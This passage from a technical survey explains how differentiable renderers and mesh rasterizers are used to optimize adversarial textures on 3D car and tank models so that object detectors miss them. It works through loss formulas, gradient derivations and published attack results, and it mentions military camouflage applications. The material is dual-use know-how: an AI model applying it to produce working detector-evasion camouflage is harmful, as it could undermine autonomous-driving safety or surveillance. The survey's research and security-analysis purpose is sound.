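# Differentiable and neural renderers for optimizing adversarial textures on 3D surfaces

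## From a detector's loss to a painted surface

An adversarial texture is a surface pattern, usually for a car or a garment, that makes an object detector miss or mislabel the object. An object detector is a neural network that identifies the things in an image and puts a box around each one. Self-driving cars and surveillance systems use detectors to find vehicles and people. People can still easily recognize a car with an adversarial texture, though it often looks garish. To optimize the pattern, a program starts with random colours, then repeatedly draws the painted object in a scene, runs the detector on the image, and adjusts the colours to lower the detector's score. To work out each adjustment, the program has to trace the score back through the drawing process to the colours, which most software for drawing realistic 3D scenes can't do.

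Researchers mostly give security reasons for this work. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats adversarial textures as a threat to autonomous driving, and *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Georgia Tech and the Technology Innovation Institute, argues that defending a network requires knowing what such attacks can do. But an army could also use these textures to hide vehicles from a drone's detector. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, who developed the vehicle attacks *DTA* (2022) and *ACTIVE* (2023), include co-authors at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, which supported *ACTIVE* with a grant. *VFACamou* (2026) comes close to ordinary military camouflage. It optimizes a texture on a 3D human model for views from drones, and a second loss term keeps the colours near a military palette.

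### What the detector outputs

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of fast detectors and a frequent target of adversarial attacks. For each candidate box, the network in Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi's *YOLOv3* (2018) predicts four coordinates, an objectness score that estimates whether the box holds any object, and a confidence for each class, such as car or person. YOLO detectors produce far more candidates than there are objects, so a filter discards the low scorers, and a step called non-maximum suppression then deletes all but the best of several boxes on the same object.

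Newer detectors differ in ways that matter to an attacker. YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score. Judging by the output grids in *Teach YOLO to Remember* (2025), it produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image, each with class scores and box values. The larger YOLO27 models of 2026, which Sapkota and Karkee cover in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025, since revised), output a compact set of classes and boxes and need no suppression step.

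An attack has to reduce the detector's output to one number, the loss L. DTA (Suryanto et al.) takes the highest confidence s that any box assigns to the target class and sets L = −log(1 − s). It uses the maximum because the attack fails if even one box still detects the car. The logarithm makes the loss steeper at high confidence. At s = 0.9 the loss is 2.30 and its slope is 10, while at s = 0.1 the loss is 0.11 and its slope is about 1.1.

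A texture can satisfy this formula by making the detector label the car a truck, but a self-driving system would brake for a truck too. In ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues therefore multiply class confidence by objectness and take the maximum over all classes. They count only boxes that overlap the true box well, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

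The usual measure of success, AP@0.5, also uses IoU. It counts a detection as correct when its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Lowering the confidence cut-off finds more of the real objects but lets in more false alarms, and average precision (AP) is the share of detections that are correct, averaged over that range. A lower AP means a stronger attack. AP for the class "car" falls just as far when the detector labels a car as a truck as when it misses the car entirely, so a low AP does not necessarily mean that the detector missed the vehicle.

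### Why a car needs a 3D model

A flat sticker is easy to simulate because, from a new angle, it looks roughly like a stretched, rotated and shifted copy of itself, and a program can apply that change directly to the flat picture. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) writes these changes as t(x) = Ax + b, where x is the picture. But a sticker covers only one flat part of a car and stops working when the camera moves to the other side, which is the main argument in DTA and ACTIVE for covering the whole body.

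No single warp of a flat image can reproduce how the pattern looks when it covers a car's bonnet, roof and four doors, so the program needs the car's 3D shape. Some parts of the pattern face away from the camera, the wheel arches hide others, and perspective shrinks the far end.

That shape is normally a mesh, a set of points in space (vertices) joined into small flat faces, usually triangles. The pattern is stored in a separate flat image whose pixels are called texels. A UV map gives each point on the surface a position in that image. A car body cannot be flattened without cuts, so the map divides the mesh into patches that meet along seams, like the pieces of a sewing pattern (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing*, 2026). The camera pose, its position and orientation, then determines which texels appear at which pixels of the final image.

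*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) skips the 3D model and repaints vehicles directly in photographs. Its patterns carried over to other detectors and to physical tests. The paper acknowledges that the method does not explicitly model geometry, material or viewpoint, and that it uses the photograph's lightness as a rough stand-in for shading. The method therefore cannot work on the albedo that a paint shop would need, meaning the surface's own colour apart from the light that falls on it.

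### The pipeline and its chain rule

Write T for the texture and c for everything else about the scene, such as camera pose and lighting. A renderer R turns the two into a picture of the object, R(T, c). The program pastes that picture onto a background B using a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere:

x = α · R(T, c) + (1 − α) · B

The detector F scores the finished image x, and the loss L compares F(x) with the correct answer y. Apart from notation, this is the formulation that Lou and colleagues give, and earlier vehicle attacks fit it too. To improve the texture by gradient descent, the program needs to know how L changes with each texel. The chain rule splits that into four factors:

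dL/dT = (∂L/∂F) · (∂F/∂x) · (∂x/∂R) · (∂R/∂T)

The first factor comes from the loss formula. The second is the effect of each pixel on the detector's output. Computing it means backpropagating through the detector, as in training, which requires the network's weights. An attacker who has these weights is in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the results. The third factor is the mask α.

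The renderer contributes ∂R/∂T, which is how much each pixel changes when each texel changes. Suppose a pixel on the car door takes 70% of its colour from one texel and 30% from the neighbouring one, and the door is in half-light, so the pixel shows half the painted brightness. Brightening the first texel by one unit then brightens the pixel by 0.35, which is one entry of ∂R/∂T. Athalye and colleagues point out that with the pose and lighting fixed, simple rendering multiplies the texture by a matrix and adds a constant; ∂R/∂T is then that matrix.

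An ordinary game engine does not output that matrix. The most important engine in this field is the one inside CARLA, an open driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built as a layer on Unreal Engine 4. Its first release included towns, pedestrians, 16 vehicle models and 18 combinations of weather and light. Along with camera images, it outputs exact depth and a label for every pixel, so obtaining the mask α needs no extra work. It renders realistic shadows, reflections and puddles, but it only runs forwards, producing pixels without recording how they would change under different paint.

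Getting the missing factor by brute force would mean changing one colour value of the texture at a time and redrawing the scene. ACTIVE's base texture is only 64 by 64 texels, but that makes 12,288 separate colour values, so each step of descent would need 12,288 extra drawings for a single camera position. The ACTIVE optimization went through 15,000 reference images 30 times, which would bring the total to about 5.5 billion drawings.

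The first attacks on simulated vehicles used black-box methods because the gradient of the detector's loss stopped at the rendered image and never reached the paint, so having the detector's weights was little help. DTA describes two of these attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a clone network to imitate the painting and detection steps together, and Wu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, keeping the textures that scored well. DTA calls the resulting loss of strength inevitable. A blind search does have much less information to guide it than gradient descent, but it can in principle find any texture that gradient descent can, so "inevitable" is slightly too strong.

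The gap can be narrowed. *Transforming a Non-Differentiable Rasterizer into a Differentiable One with Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2024) obtains gradients from an existing engine by adding extra output buffers and two small GPU programs. It doesn't obtain them for shadows or for light that bounces more than once, which are the effects that make a game engine attractive.

### Averaging over views

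A texture that works from one camera position is of little use on a moving car. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The idea is to minimize the average loss over a whole distribution C of scene settings:

minimize over T: E over c drawn from C of L( F( α · R(T, c) + (1 − α) · B ), y )

E stands for the average, and the mask and background change with c. At each step, the program draws a few random settings, computes dL/dT for each, and updates the texture using the mean gradient. Researchers choose what C includes. Lou and colleagues use camera pitch, compass angle, distance, and an environment map, which is an image of the light reaching the object from every direction. They also object to using the average, because an attack can do well on average and still fail badly from a few angles.

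The original experiments attacked classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and penalized visible changes to the object. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized shell and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. A baseball optimized to pass for an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. Most later attacks on vehicles drop the penalty and accept a conspicuous pattern.

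### The same gradients for shape, pose and light

The same chain rule applies to inputs other than texture. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Rendering*, define a differentiable renderer as one that computes the gradient of the image with respect to its shape, material, camera and lighting inputs. Replacing ∂R/∂T with the derivative for any other input lets the same gradient descent optimize that input instead, for example by deforming the object or moving a light.

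Hull and colleagues reviewed 28 works, 24 of them attacks. Texture was the most common target, with 15 works, followed by geometry (7), pose (5), illumination (2) and sensors (1); some works fall under more than one heading. They say texture leads because the first adversarial examples were flat images. One of the geometry attacks, by Liu and colleagues, moves vertices, which tilts the surrounding faces and so changes their shading in the image. Hull and colleagues also report a finding by Alcorn and colleagues that the classifier Inception-v3 mislabelled familiar objects in 97% of possible orientations. According to the survey, illumination has had little attention because few tools control it realistically across a whole scene.

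These attacks are harder to carry out in practice than in theory, because someone who paints a car chooses T but cannot control the sunlight or the camera's position. Texture attacks include lighting and camera position in c, and the optimization averages over them.

### Two things called a neural renderer

Papers on adversarial textures often report using a "neural renderer", a term that covers two different kinds of program. Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, gave the name Neural Renderer to a program that contains no neural network. It draws the same images as a standard renderer of its type, and its novelty is a set of approximate gradients that let a neural network be connected to its input or output. Three years later, Kato's survey reserved "neural rendering" for systems that learn the drawing process from data. In DTA the phrase refers to Kato's program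 on one page and to a trained network on the next, and *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (2021) equates neural with differentiable rendering. Tewari, Thies and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in Neural Rendering*, further distinguish networks that learn to draw from networks that learn a scene, which a fixed formula then draws.

Naming renderers by mechanism avoids the confusion. A mesh rasterizer, such as Kato's Neural Mesh Renderer, projects the faces of a mesh onto the image and colours the pixels they cover. A learned renderer, such as the one in DTA, is a network trained to reproduce a simulator's images when the texture changes. A hybrid renderer passes a mesh rasterizer's output through a trained network that corrects it for light, shadow and weather. 3D Gaussian splatting, the basis of R-PGA, belongs with Tewari's learned scenes because it fits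 many soft, coloured ellipsoids to photographs and draws them with a fixed formula.

All of these renderers supply ∂R/∂T, but only for the images they draw. Renderer error is the difference between the image a renderer predicts for a texture and the image the texture actually produces. The chain rule does not include this error, so the loss can keep falling while the texture gets no better at fooling a detector that receives images from a real camera.

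## How a mesh rasterizer passes gradients to a texture

The first attacks to backpropagate a detector's loss to the texture of a 3D mesh used a mesh rasterizer. The rasterizer gives exact gradients for a texture on a fixed shape, but it renders light and shadow crudely.

### From vertices to a coloured pixel

The renderer first projects the mesh's vertices from 3D space onto the image. It multiplies their coordinates by a few matrices for the poses of the car and the camera, then divides by depth, which makes distant parts smaller. The rasterizer then lists the faces that cover each pixel's centre and keeps the nearest.

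Next, the rasterizer computes where on that face the pixel falls. Three weights that add up to 1, called barycentric coordinates, describe how close the point is to each corner of the face. The same weights can blend any values stored at the corners, including their positions in the texture image. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the UV map puts the corners at texel positions (8, 20), (12, 19) and (14, 23). The pixel then falls at 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.4 across, and the same calculation gives 20.3 down.

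No texel sits at exactly (10.4, 20.3), so the renderer takes a weighted average of the four texels around that point, a method called bilinear interpolation. The point lies 0.4 of the way from column 10 to column 11 and 0.3 of the way from row 20 to row 21. The nearest texel therefore gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the other three get 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12.

The renderer then has to light this colour. In the Neural Mesh Renderer, Kato and colleagues multiply it by a brightness factor:

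s = a + (n · d) b

Here a is the strength of the ambient light, b is the strength of a single distant lamp, n is the direction the face points, and d is the direction of the lamp. A face turned directly towards the lamp has brightness a + b, and a face side-on to it has brightness a. Finally, the program composites the lit car onto a background using the mask α.

### Back from the pixel to four texels

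Suppose backpropagation through the detector gives this pixel a gradient of −0.5, so brightening it slightly would lower the loss. If the face is fully lit (s = 1), each texel's gradient is the pixel's gradient times that texel's weight:

- 0.42 × −0.5 = −0.21
- 0.28 × −0.5 = −0.14
- 0.18 × −0.5 = −0.09
- 0.12 × −0.5 = −0.06

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so all four texels get brighter. With a step size of 0.1, they rise by 0.021, 0.014, 0.009 and 0.006, which brightens the pixel by about 0.015. With half the light (s = 0.5), all four gradients would be half as large.

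One texel usually contributes to several pixels. In *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*, Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) handle this with an operation called scatter-add, which adds each pixel's contributions to running totals for the texels that pixel used. If a neighbouring pixel contributes +0.08 to the first texel above, that texel's total becomes −0.13. Texels on the far side of the car receive no gradient from this view, which is another reason to optimize over many views.

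For the whole image, the colour of pixel p is

I_p = s_p · Σ_k w_pk T_k

where T_k is the colour of texel k and w_pk is its weight at that pixel. The weights depend on the shape, the camera and the UV map, and the brightness s_p depends on the light and the direction of the face. Neither depends on the paint, because repainting a door does not move it or expose the seat behind it. With everything but the paint fixed, the image is therefore linear in the texels, and the products s_p · w_pk are the entries of the matrix ∂R/∂T.

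*MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) also multiplies texture by shading and then rasterizes the result. It can use this structure because it assumes matt surfaces and ignores shadows and light that bounces between surfaces. It also caps colours at 0 and 1, which breaks the linearity at those limits. Once a pixel reaches full white, brightening its texels changes nothing, so the gradient there is zero. The loss is still a complicated function of the texture, because the detector is not linear.

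### Jumps at edges

Changing the shape is much harder because a pixel's colour can jump as a vertex moves. Suppose a pixel just outside the car's outline shows grey road with a brightness of 0.3. As a vertex moves outwards, the pixel stays at 0.3 until the edge of the face crosses its centre, then jumps to the paint's 0.8. Occlusion causes the same kind of jump, for example when a wing mirror moves in front of a door. The derivative with respect to the vertex is zero on both sides of the jump, so it provides no signal that moving the vertex would help. *GenDR* (2022) points out that ordinary renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere, but that this does not make their gradients meaningful.

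The main differentiable rasterizers handle these jumps differently. The Neural Mesh Renderer approximates the gradient by calculating how far the vertex would have to move for the edge to reach the pixel's centre, and treating the jump as a linear change over that distance. If the vertex in the example has to move two pixels, the gradient is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Kato and colleagues pass this gradient on only if the change in colour would lower the loss. Laine and colleagues object that such gradients do not match the rendered image, which still changes in jumps.

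Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, change the image itself. They give each triangle a probability of covering a pixel:

D = sigmoid(± d² / σ)

Here d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, positive inside the triangle and negative outside, and σ sets the amount of blur. The probability is 0.5 on the edge itself. The pixel's colour is an average over all the triangles, weighted by this probability and by how near each one is to the camera. Even hidden triangles get a gradient, which helps when a program must rotate an object to match a photograph, but solid surfaces become partly transparent near their edges. The PyTorch3D library, described in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues, 2020), saves time by blending only the K nearest faces at each pixel. Users can also choose ordinary hard edges.

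Laine and colleagues' nvdiffrast keeps surfaces solid and smooths only the outlines. Where neighbouring pixels show different triangles, it finds the point where the outline crosses the line between their centres and blends up to half of one pixel's colour into the other. This point shifts smoothly as the vertices move, so the pixel colours also change smoothly. In one test, nvdiffrast recovered the shape and colours of a cube from images of only 4 by 4 pixels, but it failed at 2 by 2.

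An attack that only repaints a fixed mesh needs almost no soft rasterization. *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization* (Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) produced very strong textures with PyTorch3D's blur set to zero and its faces per pixel set to one, which gives hard edges. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says instead that jumps at boundaries, occlusions and texture seams severely disrupt the gradients an attack needs, and it uses soft rasterization to remove them. But that attack also changes only the texture of a fixed mesh, so the claim looks overstated for boundaries and occlusions. Soft blending could even do slight harm, because it gives gradients to texels on hidden faces that a real camera could not record from that position.

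Texture filtering probably matters more. When a car is far away, one pixel may cover a hundred texels, but bilinear interpolation reads only four of them. The other 96 get no gradient from that pixel, and the pixel's colour can change abruptly when the camera moves slightly. The usual remedy is a mipmap, a stack of copies of the texture, each half the width and height of the one before. The renderer reads from the copies whose texels are roughly the size of a pixel, and the backward pass spreads the gradient over all the original texels that went into the ones it read.

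Laine and colleagues tested the effect of mipmaps by learning the texture of a sphere from images taken at distances between 1.5 and 50 units. The learned texture matched the original to 32.9 decibels with mipmaps and 25.6 without, so the squared error was roughly five times larger without them. They were matching reference images, not attacking a detector, but a patterned car far down a road presents the same sampling problem.

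### The first attacks

Xiao and colleagues connected the Neural Mesh Renderer to two image classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, and to the detector YOLOv3. They used 3D models from seven classes, including aeroplanes, chairs and sofas, and gave each mesh face a single colour. For each class, they rendered images with 72 combinations of camera position and lighting, all of which both classifiers labelled correctly. They then changed either the vertices or the colours until the classifier predicted a specific wrong class, using a smoothness penalty to keep the changes subtle.

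The texture attacks succeeded in at least 98.6% of cases, even for the hardest target classes, and changed the colours by about 0.01 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But Xiao and colleagues tested each texture under the same camera and light they had optimized it for, so the results show that the gradients work but are little evidence of how well a painted object would work in the street.

Xiao and colleagues put their shape attacks through harder tests. Shapes optimized for 15 viewpoints fooled the classifier from 79% of new viewpoints within a 15-degree range, but from only 48% within a 60-degree range. When they rendered the altered shapes in Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer, with the same camera and lighting, about 60% still caused a mistake, though rarely the intended one. They did not report a Mitsuba test for textures.

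The loss for YOLOv3 was the highest probability of the target class in any box. In a simulated room, altering the shape or texture of a rabbit figure on a table made the detector miss the table.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to cars in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (DAS). They placed a car at 155 points in CARLA and captured 15,500 images, 12,500 of them for training. DAS targets a network's attention map, which marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a class score, whereas most attacks directly lower the detector's output scores. For each connected high-attention region of the map, the loss divides the total attention in the region by the number of pixels outside it. The loss therefore falls as the regions weaken and shrink.

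A second term keeps the texture close to a seed picture, such as a smiley face. It multiplies changes along the picture's edges by nine before squaring them, so a change there adds 81 times as much to the penalty as the same change elsewhere. The third term penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels.

DAS lowered the accuracy of ResNet-152, a classifier it had not used in training, from 73.5% to 32.5%. Much of that drop came from the seed picture. When Wang and colleagues left out the attention term, the car was painted with an almost unaltered seed picture, and accuracy still fell to 47.9%. The same paint slightly raised DenseNet's accuracy, from 71.9% to 75.1%, while the full attack lowered it to 55.4%. Because an ordinary picture can lower or raise a classifier's accuracy, tests of an attack need a car painted with one as a control, as well as a plain car.

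DAS covered only the roof, bonnet and doors. *FCA* (the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack), by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), used the same images and renderer but painted everything except the glass, tyres and lights. DAS added the rendered pixels to those of the original car, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues say makes it hard for training to converge. They replaced the car's pixels instead, using a mask from a segmentation network.

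FCA's loss is a weighted sum of three terms from YOLOv3's output, plus a smoothness penalty. The terms are the overlap between the predicted and true boxes (weight 0.05), the objectness score (1) and the probability of the class "car" (0.5). Combining them helps the texture transfer to other detectors. Textures optimized with the overlap term alone defeated YOLOv5 in 91% of cases but Faster R-CNN in only 56%. With the full loss, the rates were 88% and 72%.

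The table gives P@0.5, the percentage of correct detections at an IoU threshold of 0.5, a simpler measure than AP@0.5. None of these four detectors supplied gradients for FCA. The toy-car results come from photographs of a small model car covered with printed stickers.

| Test | Detector | Unpainted | DAS | DAS on whole body | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | YOLOv5 | 92.1 | 72.6 | 60.5 | 32.1 |
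| Simulated | Faster R-CNN | 86.0 | 62.1 | 51.4 | 34.0 |
| Simulated | SSD | 81.5 | 65.8 | 49.9 | 28.7 |
| Simulated | Mask R-CNN | 89.2 | 70.2 | 52.1 | 30.8 |
| Toy car | YOLOv5 | 100 | 100 | 94.4 | 65.3 |
| Toy car | Faster R-CNN | 88.9 | 65.3 | 43.1 | 24.3 |
| Toy car | SSD | 78.5 | 52.1 | 43.8 | 29.2 |
| Toy car | Mask R-CNN | 96.5 | 68.1 | 45.8 | 29.2 |

FCA outperforms DAS partly because it covers the whole car body. The FCA paper attributes the rest of the advantage to its loss function, but FCA's texture also doesn't have to resemble a seed image, which gives the optimization more freedom. The attack was far less effective against YOLOv5 on the toy car than in simulation, and the detector still found the toy car in about two-thirds of cases.

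Pestana and colleagues optimized six textures for a model of a tank, each meant to make classifiers label the tank as a different thing, such as an ostrich or a strawberry. Their loss averaged the errors of six classifiers, four of which were trained to resist adversarial examples. Those four gave the textures recognizable features of the target, and the textures transferred better to other networks.

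They tested each texture from 8 views on 21 backgrounds with 18 networks, three of which shared an architecture with a network in the training set. Mean accuracy fell from 73.4% for the original tank to between 0.1% and 8.7%, depending on the texture. As a control, they covered the tank with an ordinary picture of a banana, and most of the networks' top answers were still "tank".

Pestana and colleagues also report that adding backgrounds during optimization cut mean accuracy from 13.0% to 1.9%. The 13.0% figure is probably too high. Their results for the six textures optimized without backgrounds average about 3.1%, and including the original tank as a seventh texture would raise that to 13.1%. If they did include it, adding backgrounds lowered accuracy by about one percentage point instead of eleven.

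### What the pasted car leaves out

FCA and the tank attack both render the vehicle separately and paste it onto a background. Hull and colleagues note that differentiable renderers often lack a simulator's features, which is one reason researchers take the scenery from elsewhere. This approach is still common. Liu and colleagues use the same masking formula in their 2026 attack, though with a more physical model of reflected light.

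The rasterizer draws every pixel inside the mask. The Neural Mesh Renderer's simple lighting omits the shadows that trees and buildings cast on the car, the shadows that the wing mirrors cast on the doors, and the paint's reflections of the sky and road. The renderer also draws only the nearest face at each pixel, so the windows wrongly appear opaque and hide the seats and the street behind them.

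Outside the mask, FCA keeps the original CARLA image, including the car's shadow on the road. The shadow still fits because the new paint does not change the car's shape. A tank pasted onto an unrelated photograph of a desert has no matching shadow.

These omissions change the brightness factor s_p. Suppose two neighbouring patches of paint differ by 0.5 and the rasterizer gives both a brightness factor of 0.8, so the predicted contrast in the image is 0.4. If the car is parked under a tree and the true factor is 0.2, the camera records a contrast of only 0.1. A reflection of the sky would add light that the formula does not contain. The optimization may therefore favour a pattern that depends on contrast the real scene does not produce.

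FCA's simulated test appears to use the same rasterizer and pasting step as its training, so it would not reveal this problem. Later, *ALLUDE* (2026) tests the published FCA pattern, unmodified, on an Audi e-tron in a new rendering framework. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) uses FCA as a baseline for attacks on systems that locate vehicles in 3D.

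In March 2026, Lou and colleagues compared attacks by putting each texture on a vehicle in CARLA and capturing images from all around it, in varied weather and at several distances. In such a test, the simulator draws the shadows and reflections on the car, so a texture that relies on the rasterizer's simple lighting can become less effective.

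## Where the pattern is stored and how it is wrapped around the object

When researchers move a texture from the optimizer into CARLA or onto a real car, the lighting can change, and the pattern can also appear on the bodywork in a different position, size or shape. How likely the pattern is to change in these ways depends on how the attack stores its colours.

| Storage | What the optimizer changes | What goes on the vehicle | Where the two can differ |
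|---|---|---|---|
| Colours per face (DAS, FCA) | A small block of colours for every mesh face | A UV map made from the blocks afterwards | In the conversion |
| UV map | The texels of one flat image | The same image, wrapped in software or printed | If the vehicle has another UV layout, or the layout stretches the pattern |
| Repeated Texture Projection (DTA) | One small square | The square, repeated over the whole body | On every surface that doesn't lie in the assumed plane |
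| Triplanar mapping (ACTIVE) | One small square | The square, repeated over the whole body | In the alignment and scale of the square |

### A block of colours for every face

When drawing, the Neural Mesh Renderer reads each face's colours from a separate cube of samples rather than from a UV map. The cube has one axis for each corner of the triangle, and a point's barycentric weights give its position in the cube. The texture of a whole car is then an array of size [faces, t, t, t, 3], where t is the number of samples along one side of the cube and 3 is the number of colour channels (red, green and blue).

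Every face gets the same number of samples, however large it is. A triangle that spans half the bonnet can show no more detail than one on a door handle, and faces that nobody intends to paint still take up memory. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, count 36 colours per face in DAS and one in a related attack, TPA. They blame the small number of colours for the fact that some detectors in their simulation found cars with DAS or TPA textures more easily than cars with a random pattern. The detector DETR, for example, had a precision of 62.4% on DAS cars and 44.1% on cars with a random pattern. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because DAS also has to keep its texture close to a seed picture, which could weaken the attack too.

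Separate colours for each face are also awkward to print, since there is no flat sheet to send to a printer. To test on a toy car, Liu and colleagues had to print rendered images of the painted car and cut out the patterned parts. Any perspective or shading in those images went onto the toy as well, which may have put the older attacks at a disadvantage.

### How RAUCA optimizes the UV map directly

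A UV map is more convenient because game engines can load it directly. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu et al., 2024) explains why DAS and FCA did not optimize one. The Neural Mesh Renderer can fill its blocks of colour from a UV map, but its code lacks the reverse calculation, so the gradient reaches the blocks but not the UV map. DAS and FCA therefore optimized the blocks, then stretched and reshaped them into a UV map. This conversion is not differentiable and comes after the optimization, so gradient descent could not correct the errors it introduced.

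This gap is specific to one mesh rasterizer. PyTorch3D passes gradients to a UV map, and Liu and colleagues used it to optimize one directly. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) also uses a UV-based renderer, so the pattern stays on the model's surface throughout.

Zhou and colleagues kept the Neural Mesh Renderer for their attack, RAUCA, and repaired it in two steps. They first wrote the missing backward pass. The renderer fills each sample in a block by bilinearly interpolating four texels from the UV map, and the new code sends the sample's gradient back to those texels with the same weights.

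This still leaves many texels out. Suppose a face covers 2,000 texels of the UV map, but its block has only 64 samples. Each sample reads four texels, so at most 256 texels receive a gradient and the other 1,744 keep their initial random colours. Zhou and colleagues show a texture made this way, and most of it is noise. The noise matters because CARLA renders from the full UV map, including the untouched texels.

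Their second step reverses the direction of the sampling. The program now visits every texel, finds its face and its place in that face's block, and adds its colour to the eight nearest samples, with more weight for closer ones. It then divides each sample by the total weight it received:

S_j = Σ_k w_jk T_k / Σ_k w_jk

Here S_j is the colour of sample j, T_k is the colour of texel k, and w_jk is the weight of texel k in sample j. Every texel on a face now contributes to at least one sample, so every texel can receive a gradient when the camera sees that part of the car.

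The face still has only 64 samples, so the renderer draws local averages of the texels. If two neighbouring texels have brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1 and nearly equal weights, the renderer draws about 0.5. The gradient then pushes both texels the same way, so the difference between them remains, and CARLA would draw one light texel and one dark one. A smoothness penalty on the UV map removes such differences, which may be why it helped RAUCA so much. Removing the penalty raised the average AP@0.5 over six detectors from 8.2% to 16.0%.

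Zhou and colleagues also compared three versions of the renderer in an ablation, a test that adds or removes parts of a method to measure what each contributes:

| Renderer | Average AP@0.5 over six detectors |
|---|---|
| Neural Mesh Renderer, colours per face | 20.1% |
| The same, plus a network that adds light and weather | 9.1% |
| The same, plus direct optimization of the UV map | 8.2% |

The lighting network accounts for 11.0 of the 11.9 points gained. Optimizing the UV map directly contributes only 0.9 points, and its effect varies by detector. AP fell from 17.6% to 13.4% on YOLOX but rose from 15.1% to 15.9% on Dynamic R-CNN. Zhou and colleagues did not test the backward pass and the new sampling separately. They also moved the smoothness penalty from the rendered image to the UV map in the last version, so the repair may not account for all of the 0.9 points.

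How the pattern is stored also seems to matter less than the rest of the training set-up. FCA's published texture scored 45.2% on the same test, while the version in the first row scored 20.1%. Both use the same renderer and store colours per face, but the version in the first row was trained with a different loss and on images with 16 kinds of weather.

### Distant cars and sparse gradients

A renderer that passes gradients to the UV map still gives none to texels that are not sampled in a distant view. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang et al., 2025) points out that optimizing on close views therefore changes dense areas of the texture, while optimizing on distant views changes scattered dots.

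Their remedy, Nearest Gradient Calibration, copies gradients into the gaps. After each backward pass, the program takes every texel p in the paintable area that received no gradient and finds the nearest texel q that did. It then sets

g(p) = g(q) if ‖p − q‖ ≤ τ, and g(p) = 0 otherwise

where g is the gradient, ‖p − q‖ is the distance between the two texels, and τ is a search radius. With a radius of 4, a texel at a distance of 3 from its nearest sampled neighbour gets that neighbour's full gradient, and a texel at a distance of 5 gets nothing.

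Liang and colleagues tried radii from 0 to 16 and found that the attack got stronger up to a point and then weaker. They attribute the decline to gradients spreading beyond the surface they came from. On a UV map, a patch from the door can lie beside a patch from the roof, so a large radius can copy a gradient between parts of the car that don't touch.

The method cut AP@0.5 from 11.75% to 3.45% on YOLOv3, the detector that supplied the gradients, and from 40.95% to 18.33% on Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the optimization. It made each optimization step 18% slower. A second technique, which removes conflicts between gradients from different views, lowered AP@0.5 further, to 2.16% on YOLOv3 and 14.57% on Faster R-CNN.

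Mipmaps also fill these gaps, but they divide a pixel's gradient among the texels that the pixel covers. Nearest Gradient Calibration copies the gradient to neighbouring texels at full strength and leaves the rendered image unchanged. The result is no longer the true gradient of the image, and distant views have more influence on the texture. Liang and colleagues report no comparison with mipmaps, so we can't tell from their results which works better.

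It is also unclear whether distance explains the improvement. If sparse gradients from distant views were the main weakness of earlier attacks, those attacks should do worse on distant cars. But in Liang and colleagues' own test, the detector's AP under RAUCA was 17.1% at 5 metres and 15.1% at 15 metres, with no steady trend in between. Copying gradients also makes neighbouring texels more alike, much as a smoothness penalty does, and some of the gain may come from that.

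### What a UV map leaves open

A texture stored as a UV map only fits a vehicle with the same UV layout. *ALLUDE* had to account for this when testing published textures on an Audi e-tron. CARLA's model of the car and the model used for the published textures have the same 23,145 faces but different layouts. CARLA's layout mirrors the left and right sides, while the other gives every part of the body its own area. Loading a published texture onto CARLA's model would have scrambled or mirrored the pattern, so *ALLUDE* first copied the other layout onto it, triangle by triangle.

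The pattern also comes out differently when it is printed and applied to a real curved panel. Such a panel cannot lie flat without distortion, so the UV map squeezes some faces and stretches others. The renderer applies the same distortion at every step, and the optimizer can adapt the pattern to it, but a printed sheet keeps its own proportions.

Liu and colleagues reduce this distortion before optimizing. In the modelling program Maya, they adjust the UV coordinates of neighbouring points to minimize stretching, starting at the centre of a surface and moving outwards. They tested the result on a 1:20 model car on a turntable. Faster R-CNN detected the car in 9.1% of video frames with the adjusted layout and 45.5% without it, and detection rates were also lower for the other five detectors.

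The figures for YOLOv3 are harder to believe. It found the car in 1.1% of frames with the adjustment and 79.5% without, but it found the unpainted car in only 62.5%. Stretching should weaken an adversarial pattern, but it shouldn't make the car easier to detect than with no pattern. Every percentage in the test is a multiple of 1/88, which suggests each comes from only 88 frames, so some other difference between the prints or videos could have had a large effect.

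### One square, repeated

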